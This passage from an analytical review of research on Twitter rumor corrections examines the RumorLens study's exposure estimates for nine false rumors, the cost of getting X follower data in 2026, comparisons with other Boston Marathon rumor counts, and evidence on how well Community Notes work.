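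The study compared RumorLens only with other views of the same data. Carton and colleagues acknowledged that software could have printed the answer to each of the 18 questions, but argued that a visual tool is worth having when an analyst doesn't yet know what to ask. The study did not test that argument, because the students worked from a fixed list of questions.

### Following someone is not the same as seeing their tweets

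All these figures depend on followers being a reasonable proxy for readers. Carton and colleagues noted that their procedure would also work with a more direct measure of exposure, but only Twitter has that data.

Twitter's own logs partly support the assumption. In *Cascades*, Rotabi, Kamath and colleagues (2017) analyzed logs from 16 days in the summer of 2016, counting a view when a tweet stayed on a phone screen long enough to suggest that the user hadn't just scrolled past. In the main feed, 68% of views were of tweets by accounts the user followed, and the other 32% came through retweets. RumorLens could handle both, because it treated a retweeter as another author with their own followers. Views per retweet fell once a tweet had more than about 32 retweets. Rotabi and colleagues suggested that later retweets often go to people who have already seen the tweet, an overlap that summing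 follower counts ignores.

But they looked only at the main feed and left out tweets that Twitter had ranked by algorithm. They also didn't report what share of an author's followers saw a given tweet.

That share was probably small. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) used the view counts that Twitter began publishing in December 2022. In a sample of more than 21,000 tweets, the median tweet had seven views after about half an hour. In a second sample of about 5,000, 8.5% had no views after a full day. Half of a typical tweet's first-day views came within about 80 minutes, so a follower who was offline then had a much smaller chance of seeing it. The chance also differs between followers. *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion* (2012) found that the more accounts people followed, the less likely they were to retweet a link after receiving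 it once, presumably in part because they missed it among the other tweets.

Suppose that 100,000 people follow someone who posted the rumor, and 5,000 of them also follow someone who posted a correction. RumorLens would report an overlap of 5%. If each person has an independent 20% chance of seeing each tweet, 20,000 people see the rumor and 200 of them also see the correction, an overlap of 1%. If instead a fifth of the people see everything and the rest see nothing, the overlap is still 5%. The true overlap is probably somewhere in between, because heavy users are more likely to see both tweets. If so, RumorLens overstated how well corrections reached the rumor's audience, and the team's main finding would still hold under a more realistic measure.

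Exposure by other routes could have the opposite effect. Twitter users also came across tweets through search, hashtags and trending pages, and they read news elsewhere. In Carton and colleagues' data, more than four in five of the people who tweeted the Jay-Z rumor had no recorded exposure to it. Some may have followed people whose tweets the search had missed, but most had probably heard the story somewhere else. Corrections could reach people in the same way, and RumorLens would not have recorded either kind of exposure.

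The choice of states adds smaller distortions. RumorLens ignored repeat exposures, so someone who received the rumor from ten friends and the correction from one counted the same as someone who received each once. Carton and colleagues suggested alternative states that would show which side a person had heard from more, or had heard from last. The system also stopped tracking exposure once a person tweeted. In the example above, if follower 4 had tweeted the rumor just before Cy's correction arrived, they would never have counted as exposed to both, and the overlap would have been zero out of five. With a few hundred people tweeting and half a million followers, this hardly changes the audience totals, but the data can't be used to tell whether people who tweeted the rumor later received a correction.

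On today's X, the accounts a user follows determine even less of what they see, because the default feed also recommends posts from accounts they don't follow. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) divides a post's views by its author's followers and treats the ratio as a sign of how far X is promoting or hiding the post. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) gives more weight to posts near the top of a feed, since users are more likely to see them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses activity to estimate how many posts each user sees, assuming a fixed number a month plus some multiple of the number they retweeted the month before.

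*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) simulated exposure to 18,884 posts on X and compared the results with real view counts. The simulation spread attention too evenly, giving the top tenth of posts 82.5% of all exposure when they actually received 98.1% of views. But its ratio of average exposure between the two credibility classes of post was 0.372, close to the observed 0.334, which is mildly encouraging for comparisons between two kinds of message. Nobody appears to have tested RumorLens's method in the same way, by comparing the followers of accounts that posted a rumor or its correction with the people who actually saw each.

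Public view counts wouldn't show how many different people were exposed. Someone who looks at a tweet twice adds two views, and a total across tweets can count the same person more than once, as adding up followers does. View counts could show whether 1% or 50% of an author's audience had seen a post, but an analyst would still need follower lists to estimate how much two audiences overlapped.

### Getting the data in 2026

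Those lists have become hard to obtain. Twitter (now X) withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). By November 2024, only Enterprise customers could look up followers, according to X's documentation.

*Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes how this affected one field experiment, in which the researchers needed to know whether any of 20,000 participants had started following two health accounts. Without follower data, they tried to follow all the participants themselves and look for their names on the health accounts' pages. X let them follow only 400 accounts a day, stopped them at 5,000, and froze several of their accounts.

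In 2026 X replaced its $200 and $5,000 flat-rate plans with pay-per-use pricing (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Developers can again retrieve any user's followers, according to X's current documentation. X's price list sets the charge at $0.005 per post and $0.010 per follower, and X normally charges for the same record only once a day.

At those rates, the 616 tweets about Jay-Z would cost about $3, and the nearly 900,000 followers of the accounts that posted them would cost about $9,000. For the HIV rumor, the followers of the people who spread it would cost about $40,000 if X charged once for each person, and up to $152,000 if it charged again each time a person appeared on another follower list. Anyone who can pay can now analyze a rumor's audience, but few newsrooms would spend that much on one rumor. Old rumors are even harder to study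 because X's standard search covers only the last seven days, according to *Understanding Twitter API Pricing Tiers and Alternatives* (2026), a guide from Xpoz, which sells competing access.

Researchers who qualify under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, may soon get the data free. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the act, including €40 million for failures on researchers' access. In July 2026 the Commission announced that X would provide public data free and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape it (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an outside audit will follow.

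Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, pointed out that X had promised only "appropriate volumes" of data and that the law doesn't define what counts as public. It is therefore unclear whether researchers will get millions of follower lists. Elon Musk is also trying to have the fine overturned, and the United States has announced that it will join the effort, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

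## How far the corrections traveled

Carton and colleagues applied the exposure count to nine rumors for which they had both spreading and correcting tweets. For eight of them, at most 10% of the people exposed to the rumor were also exposed to a correction. The overlap can be small because people post too few corrections, or because they post plenty but to followers who hadn't seen the rumor, and the nine cases include examples of both.

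### Nine false rumors

The team picked three of the rumors because it happened to come across them. One was the hoax about Jay-Z's death. Another was that Fox News had accused President Obama of causing a meteor to hit Russia in order to spread concern about global warming. The third came from a September 2013 World Health Organization (WHO) report, which wrongly stated that half of new HIV infections in Greece were self-inflicted by people who wanted monthly benefits.

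The other six concerned the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. Snopes had written about them, and the team chose ones with large numbers of tweets. They claimed that:

- the dead included an eight-year-old girl, often described as a survivor of the Sandy Hook school shooting who was running for her classmates
- a man who had planned to propose at the finish line instead knelt over his girlfriend as she died
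- some or all of the victims were actors with fake injuries
- the principal of Sandy Hook, who had died in the shooting there, was at the marathon
- a man photographed on a roof above the route was involved, or the police were investigating him
- some Facebook memorial pages for the victims had existed before the attack

| Rumor | Rumor tweets | Correction tweets | Rumor tweets per correction | People exposed to the rumor |
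|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV in Greece | 3,941 | 2,996 | 1.3 | 3.97 million |
| Jay-Z's death | 349 | 265 | 1.3 | 0.56 million |
| Russian meteor | 920 | 290 | 3.2 | 1.66 million |
| Eight-year-old girl | 9,426 | 2,584 | 3.6 | 4.03 million |
| Man on the roof | 8,611 | 912 | 9.4 | 7.36 million |
| False victims | 1,740 | 184 | 9.5 | 1.28 million |
| Sandy Hook principal | 8,452 | 657 | 12.9 | 5.14 million |
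| Finish-line proposal | 9,426 | 640 | 14.7 | 4.97 million |
| Facebook pages | 12,041 | 542 | 22.2 | 7.77 million |

The published numbers contain a few errors. The finish-line rumor is listed with the same number of rumor tweets as the rumor about the girl, which doesn't fit the finish-line rumor's stated total of 10,055. The real count was probably 9,415. The total for the HIV rumor is off by two tweets, and the total for the Jay-Z rumor is off by eight. A tenth rumor, about an explosion at the White House, appears only in the paper's exposure table, with 1.14 million people. None of this changes the results much.

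The selection of rumors matters more. All nine were false, and most were large. Six arose from one event, so the nine are not independent tests. The study could only include rumors that someone had corrected, which probably makes corrections look better than they were for rumors in general.

### Reach and overlap

The HIV rumor had the smallest gap, with about 1.5 exposures to the rumor for every exposure to a correction. The Sandy Hook principal rumor had the largest, with more than 30.

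These ratios probably count each person only under the version that reached them first. If the principal corrections' entire audience had been less than a thirtieth of the rumor's, they could have reached at most 3.3% of the people exposed to the rumor. The lowest overlap for any of the nine was 3%, so nearly everyone who received that correction would also have received the rumor. But Carton and colleagues report that at most about half of any correction's audience had already been exposed to the rumor. If the ratios count only first exposures, the figures are consistent, and the rumor's total audience was closer to 15 times the correction's than 30 times.

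The share of a rumor's audience that was also exposed to a correction ranged from 3% for the finish-line proposal to 39% for the rumor about HIV in Greece. The next highest was 10%, for what the paper calls the "Sandy Hook student" rumor, apparently the one about the girl.

The share of each correction's audience that had already been exposed to the rumor helps separate the two causes. It ranged from about 1 in 10 for the rumor of Jay-Z's death to 1 in 2 for the rumor about the Facebook pages.

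The Jay-Z corrections reached many people, mostly outside the rumor's audience. They reached at most 10% of that audience. If the roughly 350,000 people who were exposed to a correction first had all belonged to it, the corrections would have reached over 60%.

About half of the audience for the Facebook corrections had also been exposed to the rumor, the highest share of the nine. But this overlap was at most 10% of the rumor's audience, so the corrections' whole audience was at most about a fifth the size of the rumor's. Even if the corrections had reached only people exposed to the rumor, at least about four in five of the rumor's audience would not have received one.

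In a summary for journalists, Resnick wrote that in several cases corrections had reached large audiences, "but the wrong audiences". That describes the Jay-Z hoax well. Most of the Boston rumors had nine or more rumor tweets for each correction, so the shortage of corrections probably mattered at least as much as which audiences they reached.

Labeling errors could distort any of these figures, but they can't fully explain the low overlap. The team labeled every tweet about the Russian meteor by hand, and that rumor's overlap was also no higher than 10%.

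### Why HIV in Greece was different

The HIV and Jay-Z rumors had almost the same ratio of rumor tweets to corrections, and similar ratios of exposure. Yet the HIV corrections reached 39% of the rumor's audience and the Jay-Z corrections 10% at most, so the amount of correcting can't explain the difference.

Carton and colleagues suggest that the HIV correction did well because the WHO, which had made the error, also helped to spread the correction. Anyone who follows an account that posts both versions is exposed to both. But this is a single case, and the team does not report how much of the overlap between the two audiences came from the WHO's own tweets. Recounting without those tweets would have tested the idea.

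The data also suggest another explanation. The average person exposed to the HIV rumor followed 3.8 of the accounts that spread it, compared with 1.4 for the rumor of Jay-Z's death. These averages are the summed follower counts divided by the number of distinct people. Somebody who follows more accounts discussing a story is more likely to follow one that corrects it, whoever made the original mistake. A closely connected audience wasn't enough by itself, since people exposed to the rumor about the man on the roof followed an average of 3.1 of its spreaders and the overlap was still 10% or less. But that rumor had far fewer corrections, so the comparison doesn't rule the explanation out.

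### Late corrections

Of the eight rumors that reached a million people, the one about Facebook pages took the least time, 1.2 hours, and the one about false victims took the most, 10.75 days. To reach half of its eventual audience, the Facebook rumor took three hours, the false-victims rumor took nearly eight days, and none of the others took more than a day and a half.

Corrections usually gained their audience later than the rumors did, with two exceptions. Corrections about the man on the roof peaked two hours before the rumor, and those about the false victims peaked three days before it, so an early correction evidently doesn't stop a rumor from growing.

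However, lateness can't explain the small overlaps. A correction posted a week late is surely less useful than one posted within minutes, but it adds just as much to the overlap.

### Whether corrections changed anyone's mind

About 1 in 8 people who tweeted the HIV rumor later tweeted a correction, the highest rate of the nine rumors. For the finish-line rumor, it was fewer than 1 in 1,000, or fewer than ten people. People may have been less willing to admit a mistake about the finish-line rumor, or they may not have known it was false, since few of those exposed to it were exposed to a correction. RumorLens can't separate these explanations because it stopped tracking a person's exposure once they had tweeted.

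Among people who were exposed to both the rumor and the correction before they tweeted, a little more than half tweeted the correction in the HIV case, compared with fewer than 1 in 10 in the Facebook case. These people may have posted in about the same proportions as everyone else, since corrections made up 43% of all tweets about HIV in Greece and only 4% of those about the Facebook pages. The difference therefore doesn't show that the HIV correction was more convincing. The Jay-Z split of eight to four fits the same pattern, but it is too small to support any conclusion.

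People also chose which accounts to follow, so those who followed both sides may have differed from other users before any rumor began. The study had no comparison group to account for this. And the counts leave out people who kept quiet because a correction persuaded them to, as in the Jay-Z case.

This kind of correction also could not reach many spreaders, because they had not come across the rumor through accounts they followed. They made up about one in four spreaders of the Russian meteor rumor and more than four in five spreaders of the rumor about Jay-Z's death.

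### Other counts of the Boston rumors

In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) at the University of Washington studied rumors about the same bombing with different data. They recorded 10.6 million tweets containing words such as "boston", "marathon" or "bomb" as people posted them, then searched for three false rumors and hand-labeled each distinct tweet they found. Rumor tweets outnumbered corrections by 44 to 1 for the story of a girl killed while running, by 18 to 1 for the claim that Navy SEALs or private security agents had planted the bombs, and by 5 to 1 for the false accusation against a missing student, Sunil Tripathi.

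In a follow-up, Maddock, Starbird and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, used more detailed labels and added the proposal rumor. Two of their four rumors are therefore also in the Michigan study, and the counts are very different:

| Rumor | Michigan: rumor / correction tweets | Washington: rumor / correction tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-year-old girl | 9,426 / 2,584 (3.6 to 1) | 90,841 / 1,931 (47 to 1) |
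| Finish-line proposal | 9,426 / 640 (15 to 1) | 2,586 / 481 (5 to 1) |

Retweets probably explain much of the gap for the rumor about the girl. In the Washington data, 97.6% of the rumor tweets were retweets, against 48.2% of the corrections. Without retweets, about 2,200 rumor tweets and 1,000 corrections remain, and the ratio falls from 47 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The Michigan team found its tweets through a search service, and a search that missed many retweets would miss a much larger share of the rumor tweets than of the corrections. Retweets also account for an apparent conflict with a study of the 2010 Chile earthquake, which found about as many denials as affirmations of false rumors. That study left out all retweets, according to *Hold that RT* (2014), a University of Washington news article about the Boston research.

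If the Michigan collection did miss most of the retweets, the girl rumor reached far more than four million people. The 10% overlap would also be wrong, though it's hard to tell in which direction, because counting the missing retweets would increase both the rumor's audience and the number of people who received both the rumor and a correction.

For the proposal rumor, the difference runs the other way because the Washington collection was the incomplete one. It began more than two and a half hours after the explosions, and Twitter capped it at about 50 tweets a second during the busiest periods. It also included only tweets that contained one of its five search words. Many early rumor tweets are probably missing from it.

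The two teams disagree too much for an exact ratio to be reliable. But they agree that the rumor outnumbered its corrections in every case, and the Washington team's reading of the tweets supports the idea of separate audiences. Starbird and colleagues found that people correcting the Navy SEALs rumor seemed to be having their own conversation, criticizing the speculation without engaging the people speculating. The Tripathi rumor was the only one whose corrections eventually overtook it, as users passed on news reports naming the real suspects. This gives some further support for the value of an authoritative source.

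Guess (2015), in *Fact-checking on Twitter*, avoided such gaps by using a commercial archive of every public tweet. A trained classifier sorted the tweets into claims and corrections. Tweets claiming that Ebola spreads through the air outnumbered corrections by 2.7 to 1 between September and November 2014. The ratio was 13 to 1 for the claim that President Obama's health care law would destroy more than two million jobs. The classifier agreed well with a human coder on both topics.

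In the Ebola case, corrections became as common as the rumor only in mid-November, after most people had stopped discussing the subject. A rising share of corrections can therefore be a sign that the rumor's spreaders have lost interest, and Guess avoided crediting the fact-checkers with the rumor's decline. The study counted tweets, not followers, so it is evidence about the shortage of corrections but not about who received them.

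### Attaching the correction to the post

In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write a note on a post instead of posting a correction to their own followers, and other volunteers rate the note. If enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, X displays it directly under the post. From then on, anyone who sees the post can also see the correction, including people who see the post through a retweet.

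Notes also reduce sharing. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) compared 575 tweets whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with 711 whose notes scored just below it. Once a note appeared, retweets fell by about 49%. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) matched about 41,000 posts with and without displayed notes and found a 62% drop in reposts over the following hours. Both studies had a comparison group, which the RumorLens data lacked, so they are much better evidence that a correction can change what people do.

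The delay limits how much notes can help. In the data Renault and colleagues used, the average note appeared after about 15 hours, when a tweet had already received almost 80% of its retweets. They estimated that notes reduced the total number of retweets by only about 16%. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, cites a finding that only 13.5% of helpful notes were in place by the time a post had reached half of its spread. Views probably come even earlier than retweets, because attention to a typical tweet fades quickly.

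As a rough comparison, if a fifth of a post's audience arrives after the note appears, a fifth of the people exposed to the post can see its correction. That is higher than the share for eight of the nine RumorLens rumors, but it applies only to posts that receive a displayed note, and most posts never get one.

More recent figures show only modest progress. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, examined 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, after X began accepting notes from AI systems. X displayed 18.0% of the AI-written notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Both kinds took a median of about six hours to receive a verdict, because human volunteers had to rate them all. For posts about health, *Better with Experience* (2026) found a median delay of six to seven hours before anyone wrote a note, and only 13% of the 48,295 health notes in that study ever received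 a verdict. AI writers could shorten the delay before a note is written, but human ratings would still take time.

X can also withdraw a note after displaying it, since display brings the note to a wider group of raters, whose ratings may lower its score. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), the number of ratings on notes that later disappeared rose by 89.5% as soon as X displayed them, compared with 17.3% for notes that lasted.

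Ordinary replies are much faster than Community Notes. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), over 99% of misleading posts had a fact-checking reply before the first note existed. The measure may count too many replies as fact-checks, since 79% of posts with neither notes nor requests for one also received such a reply within two hours. A reply also helps only people who open the conversation and scroll far enough to find it.

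A note also covers one post, while a rumor usually consists of many. The Washington team collected about 93,000 tweets about the girl, but only 3,275 were distinct, so notes on a few popular originals would have covered much of that rumor. Notes would have worked less well on the proposal rumor, which had 1,591 distinct tweets out of 3,371, because people kept retelling the story in their own words.

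Notes also don't seem to make the people who receive them more careful. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts or, for accounts whose notes X had not displayed, before and after a matched moment. On average, the corrected accounts posted as much as before, and about as much of it was misleading. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand then posted 10.2% more.
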